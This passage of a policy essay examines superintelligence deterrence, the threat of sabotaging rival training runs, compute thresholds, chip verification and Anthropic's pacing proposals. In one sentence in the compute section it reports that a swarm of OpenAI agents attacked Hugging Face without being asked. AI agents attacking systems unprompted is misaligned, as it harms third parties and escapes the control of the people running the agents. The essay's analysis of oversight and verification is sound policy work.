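Fearon's point changes *L*, the loss from waiting when the threat is real. If a government thinks *L* is ninety-nine times *C*, the harm from acting needlessly, it should act once the chance of a real bid for dominance exceeds 1%. If it thinks *L* is three times *C*, it should wait until the chance exceeds 25%. The belief that the first superintelligence wins everything could therefore lead governments in the 2020s to act on a small chance of a threat, as the belief in attack did in 1914, and it could be just as wrong.

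### Whether the threat would restrain anyone

The threat can work only if a state knows what would provoke sabotage. "Aggressive bid" describes a purpose, and a state may not have a settled purpose when it starts a training run. Bethmann's warning to Russia on 26 July 1914 had a similar defect, because the Russians could not tell from it where the limit really was.

A threshold based on capability would be clearer, but rivals would have to be able to observe that capability. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit, and later events support the objection. In December 2026, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve"), the November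 model was significantly more capable than the best model the company had on sale. A foreign analyst who judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated its capability.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends the scheme, replies that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on AI developers, since spying is their job even when the stakes are low. This is surely true, and spies might have found the three models. But Joffre had agents in Germany too, and he was not reassured when they found nothing. An agent inside a data centre's network would also create the problem Buchanan described, because watching a training run requires much the same access as ruining it.

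Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of large AI projects are bids for military dominance, and that a good intelligence service flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, 20 would be bids for dominance, and the service would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 98 of the other 980, so about five in six flags would be false alarms.

The government might choose sabotage despite the false alarms. With 98 false alarms for every 18 true ones, sabotage still looks worthwhile if *L* is more than about five and a half times *C*. A government convinced that superintelligence means domination would think *L* was far higher than that, and could attack a project it believed was probably harmless.

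It would then have to think about retaliation. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues, notes that a large strike on a data centre would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay covert, which makes them hard to deter with threats of punishment. Secrecy also creates a problem for the saboteur, because training runs often break down on their own and the victim could mistake sabotage for a fault and learn no lesson from it. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a version of Llama 3, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. In a crisis, the victim could also mistake a real fault for sabotage.

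An open attack would teach the lesson but would be much more dangerous, especially because a large data centre may also serve banks, hospitals and government offices. The attacker might think it had stopped a weapons project, while the victim judged the attack by the harm to its hospitals.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to Hendrycks and colleagues within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by RAND, calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers published a reply arguing that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a bid for dominance can itself count as an act of war. The reply is reasonable if everyone agrees that a bid is under way. If they do not, both governments will say, perhaps sincerely, that they are defending themselves.

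RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* sets out the variables that would push a government towards such an attack. The newsletter Import AI summarised the paper's conclusion as yes, a government might attack, if people believe in powerful AI. It pointed out that telling leaders how much AI might change the world could therefore also make them more willing to attack. According to the paper's abstract, uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks.

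In an earlier draft, the researchers thought the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a preventive war was more likely if a state already had artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and wanted to keep its monopoly. This is a problem for the theory of mutual sabotage, which is mostly about the country behind threatening the country in front. The leader would have better tools for sabotage and might use them on a rival that was only trying to catch up.

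Other proposals are meant to lower *L* instead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) focus on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should make its AI industry hard enough to disrupt that nobody gains much by attacking it. They draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers built nuclear forces that could survive a first strike.

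Resilience is attractive because a state can pursue it alone, without knowing what its rival intends. But it is also ambiguous, because data centres that can survive sabotage protect a country from unprovoked attack and also protect a bid for dominance from the sabotage meant to restrain it. The strategy proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on these projects staying vulnerable, so a government cannot fully follow both that strategy and the advice to build resilience.

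Kreps argues that the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees in the same collection because racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps is probably right that prolonged doubt gives governments more chances to misjudge each other. But her argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, and competitors in a fast race have strong reasons to keep secrets.

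### What computing power shows

Computing power has seemed the best thing to monitor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, notes that computing power can be measured and that only a few companies have enough of it to build the most advanced models. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI models may be everywhere, but the largest collections of chips are still closer to a niche technology, so arms control may have a way out of the dead zone.

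Lawmakers have used the number of arithmetic operations in a training run to judge how dangerous a model might be, and 10²⁶ operations became a common threshold. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than this, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs"). Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they were released. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used for training. He said much of the recent improvement in AI had come from better algorithms, though he still considered computing power an important basis for AI research.

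A rough calculation shows how little of this would be visible. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 25,000 chips would take about four months to do 10²⁶ operations. With cooling, they might draw 35 megawatts, less than 4% of a one-gigawatt data centre's supply. A satellite could easily find the building but would not show whether those chips were training a model or serving customers.

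Spending is not a reliable guide to the size of a training run either. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates for the research group Epoch AI that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, the run in the example would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. A rival who assumed the $10 billion had paid for one enormous training run would be making a mistake like Joffre's, by taking Anthropic's capacity to do something as evidence that it was doing it.

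The smaller runs also make it easier to miss a real threat. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ did not cover an incident earlier in the year in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs stop growing. If so, the most alarming kind of progress would not require new data centres.

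Readers disagreed about how much this damages arms control. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called it really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, and another commenter thought secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models might not include the strongest ones. He guessed that one of the strongest took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods need about a third as much, so a secret project would still need 10²⁶ to match it.

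Nesov's figures are guesses, but the reply is sound within limits. Monitoring still works for any capability that needs a large training run today, but only for a time, and each improvement in algorithms shortens that time. An agreement with a fixed threshold would gradually stop covering the models it was written for.

### Checking chips without giving away secrets

Supporters of verification want rivals to be able to check each other's AI development without relying on trust. The United Nations brief lists several things inspectors could check now or soon: how much computing power a developer has, where it is, how much goes to training and to running finished models, where the training data came from, and whether the developer ran safety tests.

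The hard part is letting a rival check these things without handing over the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, covers ways for two sides to examine hardware and code together. It also covers confidential computing, in which a chip keeps a program's data secret but can issue a signed statement identifying the program that ran. American inspectors could then learn that a Chinese data centre had run only a permitted program, without seeing the data. They would have to trust the chip, so both governments would need to check its design and confirm that nobody had tampered with it.

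These methods address Vaynman and Volpe's problem because they are meant to give inspectors the information they need without exposing secrets they could steal. They would still not reveal intent, since a signed statement that a company had trained a permitted model would not show what an army will do with it.

Inspectors would also have to be very thorough. Suppose a country has a million chips like those in the earlier example and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 10,000 could do about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in four months, which is below a limit of 10²⁶ but four times a limit of 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold as Anthropic recommends would catch more dangerous models, but a counting error that was tolerable under the higher limit could then hide a serious violation.

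On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,300 had signed by the time the Institute for Progress (IFP) assessed the letter. IFP recommended using US dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification tools would let both countries slow down without naive trust, as verification did for nuclear weapons.

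States have accepted close nuclear inspections, but that precedent is less encouraging for AI. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted them precisely because nuclear technology had so few other uses. The letter gave China little to check, since its signers were asking for tools that did not yet exist, and they could not bind their employers, let alone their government.

### Amodei's plan as seen from Beijing

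In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, which Amodei called the key step for making any commitment verifiable. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on limits and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance.

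In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he thinks would be infeasible and might let authoritarian states build AI first.

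Anthropic began by adopting its own 14-day wait and delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated what such steps would achieve, using a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks the figure for the delayed run is slightly too low.

| Step | Estimated delay to fully automated AI research |
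|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. This makes reassurance harder, because a very large training run is what a foreign government has some hope of detecting. The waiting period would matter far more, but it governs which model a company's researchers use internally, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to see that.

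The plan would also be weak evidence of peaceful intent even if China could confirm every part of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. If so, a government that wanted dominance could take them too. It would give up two months of its lead, much as France gave up ten kilometres, and still go on to win. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips, so an official in Beijing could read the plan as a way for America to slow down safely while keeping China from catching up.

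Lifland objects for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. A pause would be a much more convincing signal than a 14-day wait, because a state seeking dominance would be very reluctant to pause. It would also be riskier if China kept going.

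*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an established company promotes to burden its competitors. The charge has some merit, since audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. But Amodei also opposes letting a federal law override most stricter state laws or weaken companies' liability for harm, and McCandlish expects the lower computing threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably have proposed rules that burdened it less.

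Anton Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, two weeks before the November essay, that nobody knew what pacing meant or how anyone would enforce it. The waiting period partly answers this by setting a number of days. But an American agency still has to decide when a model has "significantly greater capabilities", and a rival could not check a rule that depends on the agency's private judgement.

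OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a more precise measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before it learns to do particular jobs. Companies would agree on limits for this loss and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they help a hacker.

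In September 2026, six AI companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further by proposing to publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Satellites cannot show how computing power is divided, but outsiders would have to trust the company or the evaluators for that information.

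| Proposal | What a foreign rival could learn from outside | What it could check if the other side let inspectors in |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods and government power to block models | The text of the law and any published decisions | Records of which models helped to build others |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the evaluators publish | Safety practices, if some evaluators were foreign |
| Limits on pretraining loss | The companies' own figures | A model's loss on text that both sides had chosen |
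| Limits on computing use | The size and power supply of large sites | The number of chips, and with secure hardware, what they ran |

Limits on computing use are the most promising kind to agree with a foreign rival, because inspectors can at least count chips. Export controls would make even counting them difficult. Washington would learn from an honest count of China's chips how many had got past the controls, and perhaps which smugglers to look for, so China would have a reason to refuse inspectors even if it had no secret training run.
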